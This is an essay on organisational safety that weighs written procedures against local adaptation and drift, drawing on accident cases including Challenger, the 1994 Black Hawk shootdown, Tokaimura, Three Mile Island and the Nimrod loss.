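The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* concludes that the time spent on the checklists and the fuel did not cause the 229 deaths. Its investigators calculated the fastest theoretical descent and found that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had begun trying at the moment of the urgency call. A passage quoted on a pilots' forum, in *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, gives the details. On that descent, the autopilot would have disconnected about five nautical miles from the runway. When the recorders stopped, the aircraft would have been about 700 feet above runway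 level. It would have needed at least another 36 seconds to reach the runway, and about 35 more to land and stop.

The margin is narrow. The real aircraft stayed in the air for more than five minutes after the recorders stopped, so the conclusion depends on the Board's judgement that the fire would have made a safe landing impossible well before then. A participant in another forum thread, *SR111 report released*, worried that pilots would read the finding as a reason not to hurry, when they can descend as a precaution while still diagnosing the problem. Such a descent is sensible in other fires, many of which will leave more time.

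The crew did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling, where regulations required no detectors. The Board found their preparations consistent with their not knowing about it. Their experience could not make up for the missing information. Both pilots were instructors, and the captain taught the smoke checklist in the simulator, but neither had any record of a real emergency in the air.

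The checklist was poor. The inquiry found that it would take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the aircraft hit the sea less than 21 minutes after the first smell (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022). This supports Dekker's point that a procedure can stop fitting events. But the Board's remedy was largely further formal preparation. The crew had no procedures or training for searching aggressively for the source of the smoke and speeding up preparations for an emergency landing. Such procedures would have partly spared them the choice between obeying the checklist and improvising, because the airline would have decided in advance when speed mattered more than diagnosis.

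Dekker asks organisations to train people to judge when to adapt, rather than simply leaving crews to improvise. He describes a proposal for airlines to teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded, but concedes that a general way to teach this kind of judgement remains elusive.

### Two studies of ordinary work

Disasters and flight decks are unusual cases. In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, including Dekker (2022), studied daily work in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people and about 30 aircraft. They interviewed twelve members about what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it, and identified 33 situations in which goals conflicted, usually because following a rule got in the way of productivity, safety or training.

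In 22 of the 33, people had worked out their own regular solution. Some were harmless and rather clever. For example, crews struggled during training to find the right procedure among the many they had to carry on their tablets, so somebody built a single file with shortcuts to all of them. But 12 of the 22 solutions broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the unit could not see 7 of those 12.

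The researchers judged that 19 of the 22 solutions improved productivity. They rated four as making the work safer, four as making it slightly riskier, and 14 as having no effect on safety. They found only one solution that anyone had tested for new risks, and only one that the squadron had shared with other units. They blame this secrecy on an organisation that treats every departure from procedure as a fault, since people who expect trouble for a workaround will not submit it for a risk assessment.

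The ratings came from interviews rather than accident records, and the researchers chose this squadron because it seemed good at finding local solutions. Twelve interviews there cannot show how common such solutions are elsewhere, but they give reason to doubt that a solution is safe merely because skilled people devised it.

Iszatt-White spent time with the road crews and interviewed their managers and supervisors. She attended safety meetings, rode in the vans and talked with workers over lunch. A safety officer or supervisor had to accompany her on motorways and large construction sites, and she acknowledges that the crews may have behaved differently in front of someone who could report to management.

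Much of what she saw supports the case for skill. One man was cutting a pothole into shape with a saw, wearing ear defenders, while his partner watched the traffic and pulled him out of the way of a lorry. No rule about signs or equipment could have done that. The workers thought some rules made the work more dangerous. A compulsory hard hat was little help to a worker running across three lanes of motorway with a road sign, because he also had to keep the hat from bouncing off.

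The crews were much worse at judging vibration. Years of using drills and saws can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition. Everyone seemed to know someone who had it, yet workers said they had done the job for 20 years without trouble. They went without protective gloves, exceeded the legal daily limit and estimated their exposure at the end of the day. Managers chose to ignore this. One foreman exceeded the limit, without being ordered to, to bring a tree-clearing contract back on schedule. Colleagues praised him for catching up, but he developed the condition.

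Workers usually find out at once if they misjudge the traffic, but only years later if they misjudge vibration. Experience is therefore a good reason to trust their judgement of traffic but a poor reason to trust their judgement of vibration. Judging the risk of a rare disaster is more like judging vibration, since someone can take a risky shortcut for an entire career without it leading to a disaster.

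Iszatt-White also reports that the contracts with the lowest accident rates were those where managers had adopted many high-reliability ideas. Crews there had rules too, but they could get them changed. Workers brought problems with gloves, tools and procedures to regular meetings, and managers acted on them. Iszatt-White gives no figures, and a well-run contract might have both better meetings and fewer accidents for other reasons.

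### Would it work elsewhere?

Aircraft carriers have advantages that few companies share. They don't lose customers to a rival when they spend another month training, and their crews live aboard, practise constantly and share a long tradition. A business racing a competitor, whether an airline or an AI laboratory, may want the flexibility without paying for the training that makes it safe. Rochlin and colleagues can reply that the Navy has pressures of its own, including tight budgets and a "can-do" culture in which officers hate to say they are not ready. The shortened training period, however, suggests that the system works less well when saving money takes priority.

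The Berkeley researchers also chose their cases for their success, so their work is open to the same complaint as counting violations only in accident reports. If failing organisations also had collegial planning and respected, experienced staff, those features would not explain the carriers' record. Defenders can answer that the research set out to show only that such reliability was possible. A single success is enough to show that, but not to identify the cause. Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan also doubt whether any organisation can sustain such a record.

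Even the successful organisations were not flexible throughout. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the researchers studied parts of larger organisations that did not necessarily represent the whole. Soule, drawing on his own career, points out in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that they did not study the carriers' propulsion plants. On a nuclear carrier, the crew runs those plants in Rickover's tradition of following reactor procedures exactly. The same ship therefore combined argument among colleagues on the flight deck with strict compliance at the reactor. Air traffic controllers, another of the original successes, keep aircraft apart by fixed minimum distances that allow a wide margin for error.

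Kathleen Sutcliffe, a leading writer on high reliability, says in an interview with AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety site, that organisations need a combination of top-down and bottom-up control. She also says that researchers have moved from speaking of high-reliability organisations to high-reliability "organizing". The new term partly answers the complaint about chosen cases, because it describes something people must keep doing rather than a status an organisation has won. It also makes the theory harder to test, because if an admired organisation has an accident, a defender can always say that it had stopped organising well.

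### Expertise and status

Informal authority can come from knowing the work or merely from status, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. A chief petty officer whom young officers consult has usually practised one trade for years on several ships. A fitter with thirty years on a site may have the same kind of knowledge about pumps, but crews may also defer to him about a new control system he has never used. In that case they trust him because of his status, without having checked whether he understands the system.

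Defenders of informal practice mean to defend only the first kind. Their theory requires decisions to move to the person who understands the particular problem, even if that person is junior and disliked. A senior figure's informal power can block this, so they have a reason to want some written protection for junior staff.

A written duty to speak up may not be enough to make people do so. In 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii, and nine people on the ship died. According to APSF (2003), an anaesthetists' newsletter on patient safety, the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question what their captain was doing, although their job descriptions required them to. The carrier sailors also had a written duty to stop work on the deck, but they could expect that nobody would punish them for a false alarm.

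## The case that competition and past success turn exceptions into routine

The Dutch squadron and the British road crews usually had sensible reasons for departing from the rules, and on most days no harm followed. Researchers who worry about drift accept this. Their concern is that, over months or years, competition rewards whoever works faster or more cheaply, and each uneventful day makes the latest shortcut look like a safe starting point for another.

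### Rasmussen's three limits

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades, produced the best-known model of this process. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes people at work as moving within a space that has three limits. The business fails beyond the financial limit, the job demands more than people will accept beyond the workload limit, and people lose control of the hazard beyond the safety limit. Within the space, they have considerable freedom and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

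Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People soon notice when they are near the limits on cost and workload, because the budget runs over or the crew is exhausted. They often get no such warning near the safety limit, particularly in a plant with several layers of protection, where skipping one layer has no visible effect.

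Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100, independently of the others. Once a week something goes wrong that would cause an accident if all three failed. The plant can expect one accident in a million weeks. If crews get into the habit of skipping two of the safeguards, it can expect one in 100 weeks. But the chance of getting through the next year without an accident is still about 59 per cent (0.99 to the power of 52). If that happened, the year would seem to be evidence that the two safeguards were unnecessary.

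Each person's safety limit also depends on what other people have done. Rasmussen maps the decisions behind the capsize of the Herald of Free Enterprise, which involved much more than the bow doors. Different people decided the ship's stability, the berth design, the routines for overweight lorries, the passenger numbers, the sailing times and the move to the Zeebrugge route. He describes each as trying to be cost-effective in their own department, where they could not see how their decisions combined. He thinks preventing the final trigger in such a case would probably only have postponed the accident until something else set it off.

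Rasmussen doubts that larger margins or safety campaigns will work for long, because people tend to use up a larger margin and a campaign works only while somebody keeps it going. He would rather make the safety limit visible and let people practise working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift he predicted, so the model is at least coherent. But a simulation with these pressures built in could drift even if real organisations do not.

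### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the same AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs others, was controlling both pairs. All these aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone.

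Scott Snook, an organisational researcher, used the shootdown to develop the idea of practical drift, which he defined as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, summarises Snook's four stages of drift, which depend on how tightly coupled an organisation's units are, meaning how quickly and directly an action in one affects the others.

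Snook calls the first stage "designed". Planners imagine the units working closely together and write strict rules for the worst case. In Iraq, no allied aircraft was to enter the zone until fighters had searched it, and pilots had to use a particular radio frequency and identification code once inside.

People follow these rules in the "engineered" stage, but on ordinary days the units have little to do with one another and some of the rules seem excessive. The Army's helicopters flew low and often went only as far as Zakhu, just inside the zone, while the F-15s patrolled much higher.

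People then adjust the rules to suit their own work, which Snook calls the "applied" stage. Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several such adjustments in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The helicopters had an official exception that let them fly to Zakhu before the fighters' search, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Helicopter crews stayed on the frequency for aircraft outside the zone. AWACS crews left the helicopters with the controller who handled traffic on the way to the zone, probably because handing them over for a short visit seemed inefficient. Snook says people at this stage assume that everyone outside their own group still follows the original rules.

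The "failed" stage begins when an event makes the units depend on one another again. On 14 April the helicopters flew on from Zakhu, deep into the zone. The controller responsible for tracking them thought they were still near its edge. Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead F-15 pilot picked up a slow aircraft on radar. He had no reason to expect friendly helicopters, and the AWACS crew did not tell him about any. He flew past, took them for Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", but later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

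#### Two chains of command

The helicopters and the fighters had separate commands. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, explains that the air component had full operational control of the fighters and the AWACS but only tactical control of the Army's helicopters, which flew for the Military Coordination Center. Both chains of command reported to the commander of the whole task force. A reorganisation in 1991 had removed the post responsible for communication between them, and nobody had updated the operations plan. By the time of the shootdown, the helicopter unit had sent no one to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

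The task force commander thought the coordination was working. He often flew on the helicopters and also flew with an F-16 squadron, where he saw the Black Hawks' schedule in the daily briefing. Leveson and colleagues report that the head of that squadron had gone out of his way to obtain the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The commander assumed that every squadron received the same information, but the F-15 squadron did not. The informal arrangement protected the F-16 squadron but kept the commander, who was best placed to fix the problem, from noticing it.

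Other senior officers made similar assumptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reports that, after the shootdown, the chief of staff of the US European Command said the crews should have coordinated their flights at a meeting the day before. He thought it safe to assume, "as a matter of routine", that the meeting had taken place.

The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS, had the authority to stop the attack. The rules required the F-15 pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to him, but they did not. The air component commander told investigators that this officer had no such authority, which GAO found to be wrong. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the officer in that post to stop pursuing an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations responded by repeating the reporting rule orally.

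#### How well drift explains it

The exception for the Zakhu flights and the commanders' mistaken assumptions fit Snook's account closely. The handling of the helicopters on the AWACS fits it less well. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a failed computer terminal, which separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues object that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. They also report that nobody had ever established a handover procedure for helicopters, so the crews may have been making up for a missing rule rather than drifting away from an existing one.

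The pilots' haste is even harder to explain as drift. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor, that their rivalry with the F-16 pilots had intensified, and that the helicopters posed no threat that required a quick attack. F-16s were due in the zone soon and might have taken the credit. This competition was for prestige and had nothing to do with customers or costs. A defender of written procedures could fairly say that the reporting rule was good and that following it would probably have given somebody time to stop the attack.

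### Challenger

On the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal each joint.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the booster problem to the 1970s. NASA chose Morton Thiokol to build the boosters largely because its bid was the lowest of four, although its proposal ranked last on design and development. Officials thought the proposal's technical faults would be easy to correct. Neither the company nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

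| Date | What engineers learned | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Pressure tests showed that the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol doubted that this mattered; a NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main O-ring on the second flight | They did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the second O-ring could not be relied on as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup |
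| July 1985 | Damage to another booster joint showed that its main seal had failed | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The Rogers Commission found that each time new damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable instead of grounding the shuttle to fix the joint.

#### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had blown past an O-ring. In a teleconference that evening the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged the engineers' reasoning.

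Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

According to Hardy, the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Its staff had come to believe that they first had to win an argument. Lund told the Rogers Commission that they had always had to show the booster was ready to fly, but that evening they tried to prove it would fail and were unable to do so.

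Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Only one of the six joints of this kind failed on the day of the disaster, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been false.

Boisjoly testified that he felt his managers were under a lot of pressure, but Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. None of the senior officials who approved the launch knew about the engineers' objection. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, acknowledged that he had decided not to pass it on.

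#### Vaughan's account

The official history of the Marshall centre, *Power to Explore*, summarises the Commission's case that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or to act quickly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and, in a book published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, concluded instead that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules.

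NASA's rules allowed for anomalies because no new spacecraft behaves exactly as its designers predict. When engineers found an eroded O-ring, they had to analyse it, decide whether the risk was acceptable and document the decision. Waiving a launch constraint was also a formal procedure, so people could follow every step and still change how they interpreted the evidence. In 1981 the worst erosion on any O-ring in this type of joint was 0.053 inches deep. Engineers had also cut pieces out of O-rings and found that the rings could still seal with 0.125 inches missing. The O-rings were never supposed to be damaged, but they now appeared to have a safety margin of more than two to one.

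This is what Vaughan means by the normalisation of deviance. The deviance was from what the designers had originally expected, and the rules in force at the time permitted it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI laboratories are prone to the same process, and stresses that Vaughan's account does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. On her evidence, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and she rejected the picture of them as "amoral calculators" who knew the danger and gambled.

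Her account is somewhat closer to the Commission's than people sometimes suggest. The Commission also found that NASA had followed the review process "in a procedural sense", and its main complaint was about the information that the process failed to carry. The two accounts differ on how much to blame the managers, and on remedies. NASA could enforce the rules if managers had broken them, but if they had followed the rules sincerely, stricter enforcement would have produced the same launch.

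Vaughan explains the years before the Challenger launch better than the evening before it. The engineers had gone along with earlier flights, and Boisjoly said he had been comfortable with launches inside the range of past experience. But in the teleconference they said plainly that this launch was outside that range, so at least some of the people closest to the booster joint had not come to see the danger as normal.

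### What 24 safe flights can show

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes, so NASA had 24 flights without the loss of a shuttle behind it. That sounds reassuring. Suppose each flight had the same chance of loss, *p*, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest risk that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

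(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12 per cent, or roughly one flight in eight or nine. If the true rate had been one in 25, NASA would still have had a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe flights. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000 would have taken about 3,000 flights without a loss.

The calculation favours NASA because it assumes that the next flight would be similar to the earlier ones. None of those 24 flights had launched below 53°F, so the record contained no direct evidence about a launch at 26°F.

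Counting only losses also wastes information, since crews recovered the boosters after most flights and engineers could inspect the O-rings. In the teleconference, participants argued about two flights with soot behind the O-ring, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. From those two alone, temperature did not seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights, a comparison that engineers could have made before the disaster. It counted three cases of heat damage in 20 flights at 66°F or above, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

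### The Tokaimura criticality accident

The exceptions at NASA went through formal reviews involving the customer. But at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the company changed its procedure without the regulator's permission, and a crew then deviated from the changed procedure. On 30 September 1999, three workers there set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them later died of radiation injuries.

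The plant belonged to a company called JCO. The crew was making a uranium solution for an experimental reactor from material enriched to 18.8 per cent, several times the level in ordinary power station fuel. If too much of this uranium collects in one place, a chain reaction can start. To guard against this, the process licensed by the government limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and used equipment whose shape helped to prevent a reaction, including a tall, narrow column for mixing the solution.

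About three years before the accident, JCO changed its manual to let workers dissolve the uranium powder in stainless steel buckets, which was quicker than using the licensed tank. The solution still went into the narrow column. Managers approved the new manual but did not seek the regulator's permission.

In September 1999 the crew stopped using the column as well, because it was awkward to drain. Instead they poured the solution from the buckets into a wide tank designed for a later step. The crew's leader had reportedly checked the idea with a better-qualified colleague, who agreed to it. By the seventh batch the tank held about 16.6 kilograms, nearly seven times the limit, and the reaction began.

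The crew did not know how dangerous this was. They had little training in how chain reactions start and little experience with this kind of fuel, which the plant made only occasionally. A wide tank seems merely more convenient to someone who does not know why a column is narrow. The company's manual may have made the mistake easier, because workers had already learned from it that they could replace licensed equipment with something handier.

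JCO was also under commercial pressure. It had lost business to foreign suppliers during the 1990s and had cut its workforce by about a third. This fits Rasmussen's model well and may help to explain both the quicker method and the weak training. But the link to this job is less direct, because it was a small, unusual order for an experimental reactor, while the foreign suppliers competed mainly for ordinary commercial fuel. Workers might have wanted to avoid the awkward drain even without competition.

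Tokaimura is the clearest of the three cases in that the batch limit had been calculated and written down beforehand, so the departure from it was measurable on the day.

### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Hindsight can distort accounts of drift as well as findings of broken rules. An investigator can connect the steps that led towards the accident and leave out those that people took in other directions. An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the 1994 shootdown, so many that an investigator could find support among them for almost any theory of accidents.

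Rasmussen's model has a related weakness. If an organisation has an accident, a supporter can say that it crossed the safety limit, and if it does not, that it still had some margin. Unless someone can locate the limit independently, neither outcome counts against the model.

Many departures from procedure also cause no accident. JCO used its buckets for about three years without a chain reaction, and might have continued if the crew had kept using the column. Other departures are improvements, like the F-16 squadron's effort to get the helicopter schedule. If organisations treated every departure as the start of a disaster, they would lose useful adaptations along with harmful ones, and staff would have reason to hide both, as in the Dutch squadron.

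Case studies cannot show how common the harmful kind is. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this about their three cases: Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases for the quality of the records, and say that such cases establish how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

A better test would start before any accident. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 plants and judge that 100 are drifting dangerously. Over the next five years, five of those 100 have a serious accident, as do nine of the other 900. The rate is 5 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second, so the auditors have detected something real, even though 95 of the 100 plants they flagged had no accident. If the two rates were the same, the auditors' idea of drift would be of little use.

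If this account is right, departures from written procedures should also accumulate during long runs without an accident, increase faster when competition tightens, and decline after a serious scare. Repeated audits could test each of these predictions, and economists have separately studied the link with competition.

### What to look for before an accident

The most direct evidence is the condition of the safeguards. The 1994 shootdown followed more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flight hours without a major accident, a record that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited afterwards. Yet the AWACS mission commander that day had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. His crew had completed one of the two simulator sessions they were supposed to have, with some members missing. Two instructors were aboard to explain local practice to the newcomers,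 but one was taking a break and the other was napping. An inspector could have found most of these problems at any time, regardless of the accident record.

Organisations can also decide in advance which result would make them stop, and then count how often they change that limit. Before the first shuttle flight, no O-ring damage was expected. A manager who had written that down, with a promise to redesign the joint if it proved wrong, would have had to break the promise openly when damage appeared in 1981. Changing a limit can be justified, since some early limits prove too cautious, but the reason should be new knowledge about the hazard. As the 24-flight calculation shows, the safe return of the last flight is weak grounds for a change.

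Asking neighbouring groups the same question would reveal a different kind of drift. If someone had asked the helicopter crews, the F-15 pilots and the AWACS controllers which radio frequency a Black Hawk used inside the zone, their answers would not have matched. Nobody has to decide whose practice is correct to make this check. It would also have distinguished the F-16 squadron's harmless workaround, which required nothing of anyone else, from the Zakhu exception, which was safe only if the fighter pilots knew about it.

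Near misses are also useful if somebody collects and analyses them. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and had asked for radios that could reach the fighters, but they got them only after the accident. In January 2025 another Army Black Hawk collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The pilots could hear the control tower but not one another's replies, because helicopters and aeroplanes used separate frequencies, as Midwest Flyer's *Black Hawk Crew May Have Missed ATC Transmission* explains. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, criticised the aviation regulator and the Army for not sharing and analysing data that could have revealed the risk beforehand.

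## The case that compliance on paper can hide danger

Inspecting safeguards and collecting near-miss reports both create records, and critics of paper compliance worry that organisations will maintain the records and neglect the hazard. Most of these critics accept written records but want someone with no stake in the result to check them against the equipment. Some also doubt that any set of instructions can be right for certain technologies, an idea that comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow.

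### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, sorts hazardous systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if small failures in separate parts can combine in ways its designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the late stage can disrupt the earlier one. On an assembly line, a fault usually stays where it began. A system is tightly coupled if failures spread fast and there is little slack to absorb them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can usually cover for an absent teacher.

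The two properties require opposite ways of making decisions. When failures spread fast, people have no time to confer, and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system, so they need to set the responses in advance and have everyone follow them. But the prescribed response may be wrong when failures combine unexpectedly, and only the operators closest to the equipment have much chance of working out what is happening. A nuclear power station has both properties. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems usually erred towards central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He concluded that society should redesign, scale back or abandon systems in which an accident could kill hundreds of people.

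The researchers who studied aircraft carriers thought they had seen organisations combine central control and local discretion, with authority moving down to the deck as operations sped up. Karl Weick, a member of this school, argued that a strong shared culture makes this possible, because people who have absorbed the same priorities can act alone and still do roughly what their superiors would have ordered.

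Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations in those studies never faced the dilemma. Air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or divert them. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organisations make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Where that is true, unexpected combinations of failures should be rare.

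Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic. Perrow shows convincingly that extra safety devices add complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an additional safeguard, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also make a system safer by using less dangerous materials, removing unnecessary connections or adding slack, though these changes often make it less efficient. If Dulac and colleagues are right, an organisation may be able to avoid Perrow's dilemma through better design, but a company under competitive pressure may not want to accept the loss of efficiency.

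### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania opened, as it was supposed to, when pressure in the cooling system rose. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that a light in the control room had misled the operators. They took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

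Emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators cut this to less than 100. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, fill up. Its water level was high, so they thought the system had too much water. But pockets of steam were forming in the cooling system, which made the level misleading. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

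The operators had a written procedure for a relief valve that stuck open, but it omitted the crucial fact that the reactor would go on losing coolant until somebody closed a second valve behind the first. The procedures for a loss of coolant and for running the pressuriser were also inadequate. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

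The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not examined this kind of accident closely either. When it licensed plants, it concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. A 1974 government study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do as much harm, but the NRC did not use the study systematically when it reviewed designs. A plant could therefore pass its licensing review even though its operators were unprepared for a small leak.

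Perrow counts four failures in the accident, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. About two hours in, somebody who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and Perrow believes this saved the rest of the core from melting. That supports his view that complex failures need local judgement. But the operators who cut back the pumps had also been using local judgement all morning. Being close to the equipment was not enough while their instruments and training were both misleading.

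#### Warnings before the accident

The accident followed earlier warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the level in the pressuriser was rising. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the crew closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978, and an engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, independently analysed the problem and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the companies running the reactors what operators should do.

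These warnings make Three Mile Island an awkward example of Perrow's theory. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and fails anyway, and he did not think the people running Three Mile Island had tried very hard. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable", but only given the poor training, unclear procedures, badly designed control room and ignored warnings. All of those can be corrected, whereas Perrow claims that a serious accident would eventually have happened even if they had been.

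GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which compared eight investigations, supports the more ordinary explanation. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important. Barkett and colleagues offer a third explanation, that years of improvised workarounds left the operators unable to recognise a real emergency. This fits the Commission's findings less well, because the decisive mistake, cutting back the pumps, came from the operators' training.

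### Sagan on what organisations learn

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives a general explanation for failures to pass on lessons, such as that of Davis-Besse. He studied accidents and near misses in the organisations that controlled American nuclear weapons, and compared how well Perrow's theory and the high-reliability theory explained them. According to Perrow, who had a stake in the result, the high-reliability theory explained them less well.

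Sagan's main addition to Perrow concerns the interests of groups within an organisation. Reporting a near miss may damage an officer's career and his unit's reputation, so he has a reason to describe it as a minor fault or one person's error. Secrecy then prevents other units from comparing the report with their own experience. The organisation records that it has investigated the event and corrected the cause, but it may have corrected the wrong one. Sagan found that training was often ineffective, that people learned nothing from many accidents, and that some of the lessons they did draw made things worse.

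Blame has a similar effect outside the military. Perrow points out that if investigators can blame an operator, the company only has to retrain or replace someone, which is much cheaper than redesigning the plant.

The high-reliability school can reply that good organisations recognise this danger and work against it. The carriers did not punish sailors for false alarms, and La Porte and Consolini describe people who fear being lulled into thinking they have prepared for everything. They also report that leaders in these organisations treat both safety and performance as top priorities, and that everyone agrees on this. Dulac and colleagues answer that such agreement is easy when landing aircraft safely is most of the job, as on a carrier in peacetime. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's managers were saying that safety came first, while the agency gave its shuttle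 staff a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

Defenders of the high-reliability view also point out that none of the weapons in Sagan's study ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan takes the near misses as signs of how close these organisations came to disaster, but the same events could show that the safeguards worked. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what kept each near miss from becoming an accident. A planned safeguard or a trained person stopping it would support the high-reliability view, while the weather or somebody happening to stand in the right place would support Sagan's.

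### What a safety case is for

Sagan and Perrow focused mainly on what organisations learn from things that go wrong. A safety case is an attempt to find the hazards before anything goes wrong. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

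Safety cases spread through British industry partly because of Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha. Cullen saw a safety case as a way for a company to show itself that its work is safe, so the success of a safety case depends on the company doing the thinking.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air, one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in an enclosed bay low in the fuselage, where the crew could not reach a fire. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

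The Military Aviation Authority stresses that the crew flew the aircraft correctly and that engineers had maintained it correctly. If the fuel overflowed during refuelling, as Haddon-Cave thought most likely, no part failed. The danger was in the design. The manufacturers had fitted the hot duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

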